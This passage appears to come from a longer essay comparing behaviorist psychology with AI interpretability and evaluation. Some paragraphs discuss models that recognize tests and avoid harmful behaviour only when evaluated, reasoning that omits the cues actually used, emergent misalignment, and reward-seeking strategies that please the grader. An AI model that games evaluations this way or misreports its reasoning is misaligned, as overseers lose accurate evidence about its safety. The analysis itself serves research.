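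*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated this kind of test on 23 open models. With the same limit on the loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many. An explanation of one predicted word therefore gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it is easy to describe. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected to Cammarata's essay on similar grounds, writing that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

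In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested how useful neurons are for safety work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Used as steering directions, they did about as well as trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also compared fine-tuned models with the originals, including some with emergent misalignment, and found that fine-tuning reuses what neurons already did. This finding agrees with Wang and colleagues' explanation of persona features and doesn't depend on a sparse autoencoder.

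Some researchers are no longer waiting for the question of units to be settled. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Jack Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely. It now prioritizes near-term safety problems and studies models at several levels of detail. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves observers less to read.

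Researchers can also study larger units. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) grouped the features of a sparse autoencoder into 270 "parcels" according to the tasks that activate them. Suppressing the parcels most closely linked to an ability reduced the model's performance more than suppressing unrelated ones. The number 270 is less certain, because it maximized a score that partly measured how well the parcels could be described. But a unit can be useful without being the smallest or the only correct one. Packard and McGaugh silenced brain regions containing many cells, and they could tell that rats still knew the place even though they didn't find out what any single cell did.

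## The argument from precedent, premise by premise

Researchers can now read and change a network's internal states, but that alone doesn't show that AI research should be about those states. Some writers support this further step with the history of psychology. Their argument runs:

1. Stimulus-response psychology failed because it excluded internal representations.
2. AI research now makes the same exclusion.
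3. So AI research needs the same remedy, which is to study what its systems represent.

### Two versions of the argument

Davies and Khakzar gave an early version of this argument in 2024. They list language acquisition, concept learning, problem solving and working memory as subjects on which behaviorism failed. Their remedy draws on the vision scientist David Marr, who described systems at three levels. For a pocket calculator, the first level is the task of adding numbers, the second is the representation of digits and the method of carrying, and the third is the circuitry. Researchers know the third level of a neural network completely. But Davies and Khakzar point out that until someone interprets the network, researchers can fill in the second level only trivially, by calling the network's lists of activations its representations and its whole calculation its algorithm.

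Konigsberg's version of the argument concerns how the field tests its models, not the theory of deep learning. GPT-4's score of 86% on MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, is a measure of performance. Konigsberg complains that developers present the score as if it established that GPT-4 has broad language understanding, which is a hidden property, or what psychologists call a construct. Different mechanisms could produce the same output. A model might break a problem into parts and work out each one, or it might recall a similar problem from training. The score is based only on the output, so it doesn't show which mechanism the model used.

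Konigsberg wants researchers to support claims about constructs separately, collect evidence about internal processes, work out how different processes would fail, and track how abilities develop during training. Someone could accept all of this and still expect the best theory of how networks learn to be about training data and error rates.

### Why psychology changed

The first premise assumes that psychologists gave up stimulus-response theory and did so because of what it left out. Historians dispute both points.

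Baars (1986), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Psychology*, drew on interviews with psychologists from both sides to describe a "quiet revolution" between 1955 and 1965. Leahey (1992), in *The Mythical Revolutions of American Psychology*, replied that there had been no revolution. Leahey combined the standards of three historians of science. Thomas Kuhn had argued in a 1962 book that a revolution begins when a ruling theory meets important results that it can't explain. I. Bernard Cohen and Roy Porter also required that the scientists involved recognize the revolution as one. Leahey found no such results behind the rise of cognitive psychology, and he found that psychologists between 1955 and 1965 hadn't thought they were making a revolution. Baars's interviewees talked about good experiments, but Leahey thought psychologists who already favored the cognitive approach had devised them to persuade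 others.

In 1971 the psychologist David Palermo offered a list of results that behaviorists couldn't explain, starting with Kuenne's finding that children's discrimination learning differs from that of animals. Leahey answered that stimulus-response theorists had used these results to improve their theory, by adding chains of inner responses like the Kendlers'. The improved theory was doing well in the early 1960s. Leahey suspects that Kuhn's book itself created the sense of revolution. James Jenkins, who ran a center for research on human learning in Minnesota, recalled that everybody carried a copy.

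Most of this doesn't affect the argument from precedent, which doesn't require a revolution in any of these senses. It requires that theories with representations did better because of those representations. On this point Leahey overstates the case. The middle-size problem and Spence and Lippitt's maze were hard for particular stimulus-response theories to explain. But Leahey is right that theorists often responded by adding inner states and keeping the rest of the theory. So the history supports a narrower premise, that stimulus-response theories without inner states failed to explain behavior in certain tasks.

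It is also doubtful that behaviorism ever dominated psychology or that it declined quickly. Braat, Engelen and colleagues (2020), in *The Rise and Fall of Behaviorism*, analyzed 119,278 articles from psychology journals published between 1920 and 1970. For each decade, they used a computer to group the 200 or so most-cited authors by how often articles cited them together. The table compares the group or groups containing most of the behaviorists with the largest group, which in every decade consisted mainly of researchers on mental testing and personality.

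| Years | Behaviorist share of most-cited authors | Largest group's share | Citations to behaviorist groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920–1930 | 19% | 32% | 2,280 |
| 1931–1940 | 25% | 38% | 8,363 |
| 1941–1950 | 28% | 33% | 9,157 |
| 1951–1960 | 27% | 43% | 18,696 |
| 1961–1970 | 28% | 35% | 35,549 |

The behaviorist share held steady through the decades of the supposed revolution, while the number of citations roughly quadrupled because the field was growing. In the 1960s a separate group of cognitive psychologists appeared, making up 23% of the authors.

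These figures need careful interpretation, because critics cite the people they criticize and the behaviorist groups included some Gestalt and developmental psychologists. The study also can't show a decline after 1970. For the following decades, Braat and colleagues mention an earlier study by Richard Robins and others, which found that behaviorism had declined and that cognitive psychology was the most prominent school in the 1990s. Citations may also understate behaviorism's influence, because terms such as "reinforcement" and "extinction" became more common in article titles until at least the 1950s.

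Behaviorism never disappeared. An article in The Psychologist reports that Skinner's version has grown since the 1950s, though in relative isolation from the rest of psychology. Roediger (2004), in *What Happened to Behaviorism*, also doubted that it had disappeared. Behaviorism's survival doesn't show that it answered its critics. But behavior analysis has been useful where someone controls the consequences of behavior, as in classrooms and clinics, so a science can make some progress without a theory of representations.

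The computer may have changed psychology more than any experiment did. John Staddon writes in *The New Behaviorism* that it let psychologists simulate ideas about the mind, which answered the behaviorist complaint that such ideas were inexact. In the 1950s, Newell and Simon's Logic Theory Machine proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Anyone could confirm that the program had intermediate steps by printing them out. Leahey similarly finds that the main causes of the change came from outside psychology, in linguistics and computer science.

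AI research can't repeat this part of the history. A neural network is already a working program, so nobody needs a demonstration that a machine's internal states can guide what it does. But researchers lack a readable description of those states. Sripada (2026), in *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*, grants that building a system is not the same as understanding it, but adds that researchers can inspect, retrain and damage a working system, which gives them a much better starting point.

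Historians explain behaviorism's failure in different ways, and their explanations lead to different advice for AI. Staddon also blames Skinner's followers for their hostility to formal theory, which held back behaviorist work on neural networks, a natural next step. If that was the mistake, AI researchers should build formal theories, and learning mechanics would qualify even if it didn't describe what any particular model represents. George Mandler's *Origins of the cognitive (r)evolution* (2002) instead traces the failure partly to Watson's insistence that human and animal behavior are continuous, which left behaviorists unable to address central questions about people. On that account, the danger is assuming that results from simple systems carry over to complicated ones, a risk that interpretability researchers also run when they study very small networks.

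Mandler adds that psychologists outside the United States had largely kept the older interest in the mind, because behaviorism never took hold there. George Miller puzzled an Oxford audience in 1963 with a talk attacking the behaviorists, and later learned that England had only three, none of whom had attended.

### What AI research leaves out

The second premise is ambiguous because behaviorists held at least three separable theses: that only behavior is evidence, that laws should link only observable quantities, and that all learning is association. Evaluation, reinforcement learning and the theory of deep learning each relate to these theses differently.

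AI evaluation comes close to the first thesis because most benchmarks record only a model's answers, but it plainly violates the second. A developer who concludes from a high score that a model can reason has inferred a hidden ability from behavior, which Skinner would have disliked even more than Konigsberg does. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. A strict behaviorist could accept this as a definition, since it makes intelligence a summary of test results. On Konigsberg's account, AI developers make the mistake that MacCorquodale and Meehl described, where they use a term to summarize results and then treat it as the name of a thing.

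Konigsberg's main evidence comes from further tests of behavior. In 2023 Freda Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to grade-school math problems, and the scores of GPT-3.5 and other models fell, in some conditions by more than 20 percentage points. They changed the questions and counted correct answers, which Watson would have had no reason to forbid, yet Konigsberg describes such researchers as breaking the behavioral framework's restriction.

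The same is true of an experiment that Konigsberg presents as a model of cognitive method. In 1960 George Sperling showed people a grid of letters, typically twelve, for a twentieth of a second. People could name only four or five. In another condition, a tone after the letters vanished indicated which row to report. If the tone came immediately, people could name nearly every letter in that row. Since they couldn't know in advance which row it would be, all the letters must still have been available to them. They named fewer letters when the tone came later. From these reports alone, Sperling inferred a visual memory that holds a great deal and fades within a fraction of a second.

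Cognitive psychologists therefore gave up the thesis that laws link only observables, but for the most part they still treated behavior as their evidence. Mandler told Baars that he had no direct access to other people's experience, only to their behavior, and that in this sense everybody was a behaviorist.

Konigsberg argues that better benchmarks can't remove the difficulty, because the results of any input-output test are compatible with several mechanisms. This is true of a single score, but more varied tests rule out more mechanisms, and one of Konigsberg's own proposals is such a test. It would mix problems that have a familiar form but new content with problems that have a new form but familiar content. A model that reasons should do better on the first kind, and one that relies on memory should do better on the second. Enough such tests might leave only rivals like Anderson's, which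 differ in format but never in behavior. But nobody can run every test, and examining a model's internals may sometimes be quicker.

A model's written reasoning can leave out part of the process that led to its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models misleading cues about which answer was right, and the models often followed the cues while writing explanations that never mentioned them. Konigsberg treats written reasoning as behavior that we have to interpret like any other. That seems right, though written reasoning is still useful evidence when researchers can check it.

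Reinforcement learning resembles Skinner's experiments more closely. A model produces an output, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to produce similar outputs. But this describes how the model is trained, and engineers can use the method without believing that reward history best explains the trained model. Many of their systems also contain a part built to predict future reward, which Skinner would have called an expectation and objected to including.

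The theory of deep learning excludes even less. Scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data, link observable quantities in the way Skinner recommended. But theorists of feature learning study changes in hidden activations, and nobody in the field seems to think this improper. In Davies and Khakzar's account of interpretability research, nobody had to overthrow a ban on studying internal representations. They write that researchers began studying them at about the same time as they began explaining single outputs. Explaining outputs attracted more attention while most networks were classifiers, and interest turned toward internal representations once general-purpose models arrived.

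So the second premise describes a habit of scoring models by their final answers and then discussing the scores in psychological terms, but it is mistaken about AI research in general.

### How networks differ from rats and people

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would depend on whether networks are like people and rats in the respects that made representations useful to psychologists.

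One difference is that researchers can inspect a network's internals and copy it. This makes wrong guesses about representations easier to catch, but it also helps behaviorists. Packard and McGaugh tested the same rats on day 8 and day 16, so the first test might have affected the second. With a network, a researcher can instead test a thousand copies, each under a different condition. With the original data and enough money, the researcher can also repeat the training with some examples left out. Skinner wanted laws that connect an organism's history with its behavior, but he never had this much control over an animal's history.

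Engineers also know the training rule, because they write it, whereas Hull spent much of his career trying to work out how reward changes behavior. AI researchers therefore don't need to infer hidden quantities to discover how learning works, which was one of the main reasons psychologists inferred them. But knowing the rule doesn't make it obvious what a particular network has learned. The two lamp networks, for example, agreed on every training case and differed at half brightness. The known rule therefore weakens the comparison with psychology, but researchers still have a good reason to examine the network.

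People disagree about whether networks have cognitive states at all. Konigsberg accepts that this limits the analogy, since psychologists generally agreed that people have inner processes and argued about how to study them. Konigsberg also sees the dispute as a reason to look beyond behavior. When a person reports pain, we know they have nerves that carry pain signals, a body that can be injured, and a childhood in which they learned what pain means by feeling it. We don't have this supporting evidence when a language model reports pain.

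The reply works for claims about pain or understanding. But researchers can assess claims about internal representations without settling whether a model understands anything, because a taxi model can still have a state that carries its position, guides its turns and is sometimes wrong. Problems arise when researchers describe such states in the vocabulary of everyday psychology. Friedman and Duede discuss a study by the philosopher Iwan Williams, who asked whether language models have intentions. A model writing a couplet can represent a possible last word, such as "hat", well before the end of the line. But a rhyme that it doesn't use, such as "cat", may also influence what it writes. Williams took this as evidence against a real commitment to the first word. Friedman and Duede answer that people who make plans often keep a second option open and let it affect how they carry out the first.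 Philosophers can thus agree about what happens inside the model and still disagree about whether it has an intention.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Pylyshyn raised a similar problem when he suspected that people in imagery experiments were acting out what they knew about seeing, but it is more serious when a test is meant to decide whether a model is safe. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of ordinary tasks, never does it in a test that it recognizes, and recognizes 90% of tests. In 1,000 tests, evaluators should expect to see the behavior about once instead of ten times. If they could find an internal state that represents "this is a test", they could set aside the 900 runs in which it was active. They should still see the behavior about once in the remaining 100, which would give the correct rate of 1%, provided that the tests the model didn't recognize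 resemble its ordinary tasks.

This problem seems a stronger reason to look inside AI models than anything in the history of behaviorism, but it doesn't make behavioral tests useless. Friedman and Duede, who raise the problem, see it as a question of how to design such tests. Højmark and colleagues reduced it by training beliefs into models instead of stating them in the prompt.

Finally, safety decisions may depend more on prediction than on explanation. A company deciding whether to release a model has roughly Skinner's goal of predicting and controlling behavior. If the model makes no harmful errors in 3,000 tasks chosen at random from its future work, we can be about 95% confident that its error rate on such tasks is below 1 in 1,000, regardless of how it works internally. Konigsberg concedes that behavioral evaluation is sufficient when a system will work under the conditions of the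 test. The calculation no longer holds when the tasks change. A theory of the model's representations could then be more useful than the test results, but only if it predicts the new behavior better, which researchers have to show case by case.

### Opposite lessons from the same comparison

Some writers compare AI with psychology or neuroscience and conclude that researchers should put less effort into studying mechanisms. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott base their case on complexity. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following each molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If an explanation that short were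 adequate, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far simpler. Such a short explanation also leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

They support this with the field's record. In 2023, for example, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that perform one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts did worse at it, so they explained at best part of how the model does the task.

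The argument about size is weaker than it seems, because an explanation doesn't have to reproduce the whole model. Beckmann and colleagues could explain why the taxi model makes certain wrong turns while leaving out nearly everything in its weights. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, but it also applies to the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. That approach also studies representations, so their objection is to explanations built up from neurons and circuits. The history of psychology supports this objection, since cognitive psychologists of the 1960s made most of their progress without knowing what individual neurons did.

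Friedman and Duede want researchers to begin with behavior. They follow John Krakauer and colleagues, who argued in 2017 that neuroscientists had become too absorbed in the brain's components. To understand flight, for example, researchers have to notice first that birds fly, then that they do it by flapping their wings, and only then ask what feathers contribute, because nobody would discover flight by examining an ostrich feather.

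Their more detailed example is a fish that finds objects in the dark by producing a weak electric field. When two such fish meet, each adjusts its field to avoid interfering with the other's. Scientists had studied this response with electrical signals that covered the whole fish. By watching fish hunt, they learned that such signals come mainly from other fish, whereas prey affects only a small part of the fish's body. When they tried signals that covered only a small area, they found a filtering mechanism in the nervous system that the earlier experiments had missed.

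For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the instructions, the type of request, the tools available and the length of the conversation. In a 2025 study they cite, Jiayi Geng and colleagues asked models for opinions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and gave them related choices, such as between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated the subject or read about it, they answered again, and both their stated opinions and their choices shifted significantly. Geng's group found this without examining the models' internals, and users who rely on a model through long conversations need to know about it.

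This is good advice about where to start, and it fits Packard and McGaugh's experiment, in which they needed the right behavioral test before they could learn anything from the injections. But the fish researchers later found a mechanism, and Friedman and Duede don't say that behavior is enough. Behavior also doesn't always have to come first. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active before any misaligned answers appeared.

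Bugallo (2026) goes further and argues that the success of neural networks vindicates Skinner. On this view, a model's output is its overt behavior, and the activity of its hidden layers is covert behavior that obeys the same laws. A prompt is a set of stimuli that signal which responses were reinforced before, and gradient descent serves as the reinforcement. A new sentence is a new combination of learned associations. A large network that seems to follow a rule has learned a regularity of its environment at an abstract level. Bugallo concludes that looking for the exact computation behind an answer is futile, because many different computations would have produced the same behavior under the same training pressures.

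This view has some support. Separately trained language models learn similar representations of many nouns, as one would expect if the training data mattered more than the details of each network. The view also explains why using better data and larger networks has worked so well without anyone designing the representations.

But gradient descent usually isn't reinforcement in Skinner's sense. Reinforcement depends on what happens after a response the learner has made. When engineers train a language model on existing text, each update depends on the correct next word, even if the model has never produced it. Networks that behave alike during training may also differ afterward, as the lamp networks did. And if hidden activity is covert behavior, a behaviorist has good reason to measure it, since researchers can now do so as reliably as Skinner counted pecks.

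Bugallo compares behaviorists with Gregor Mendel, who found laws of heredity without knowing about genes. The comparison better supports cognitive psychology, because Mendel inferred a hidden state from visible traits alone. He crossed purple-flowered peas with white-flowered ones, and the offspring had only purple flowers. When he let the offspring fertilize themselves, about a quarter of the next generation had white flowers. He inferred that the purple plants had carried something for whiteness that didn't show.

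### Selection by consequences

Radical behaviorism fits reinforcement learning better than it fits training on text. In a 1981 article, Skinner argued that reinforcement selects behavior within a lifetime much as natural selection selects traits over generations. For an idealized form of reinforcement learning, this is literally true. Suppose that a model gives response i with probability pᵢ and that the response earns reward rᵢ. Each training step then changes the probability by:

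change in pᵢ = η pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

Here r̄ is the model's average reward and η sets the step size. Responses with above-average reward become more common, and the others become rarer. Biologists use the same equation for competing types in a population, with reproductive success in place of reward.

If consequences select behavior in this way, the mixture of training environments should affect which strategies spread. More varied training may favor strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

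An invented example shows why this is plausible. Suppose a trick works in only one environment and gains 1 unit of strength per round of training there. A general strategy, doing whatever the grader seems to reward, gains 0.8 units per round in any environment. After 1,000 rounds in a single environment, the trick has gained 1,000 units and the general strategy 800. If engineers spread the 1,000 rounds evenly over ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick gains only 100 units and the general strategy still gains 800.

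Skinner would have recognized this kind of account, since it explains a model's tendencies by the consequences its behavior had during training. Engineers can also act on it by changing the mixture of training environments.

The difficulty comes when two strategies earn the same reward. Being honest and pleasing the grader do so as long as the grader rewards honesty. In such cases, the equation above multiplies both probabilities by the same factor at every step, so their ratio never changes. Consequences can't explain which strategy prevails, and the difference matters once the grader starts rewarding something else. "Seeking reward" is also an awkward trait for a behaviorist, because no fixed set of responses defines it. A reward-seeking model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader wants, and it may be mistaken.
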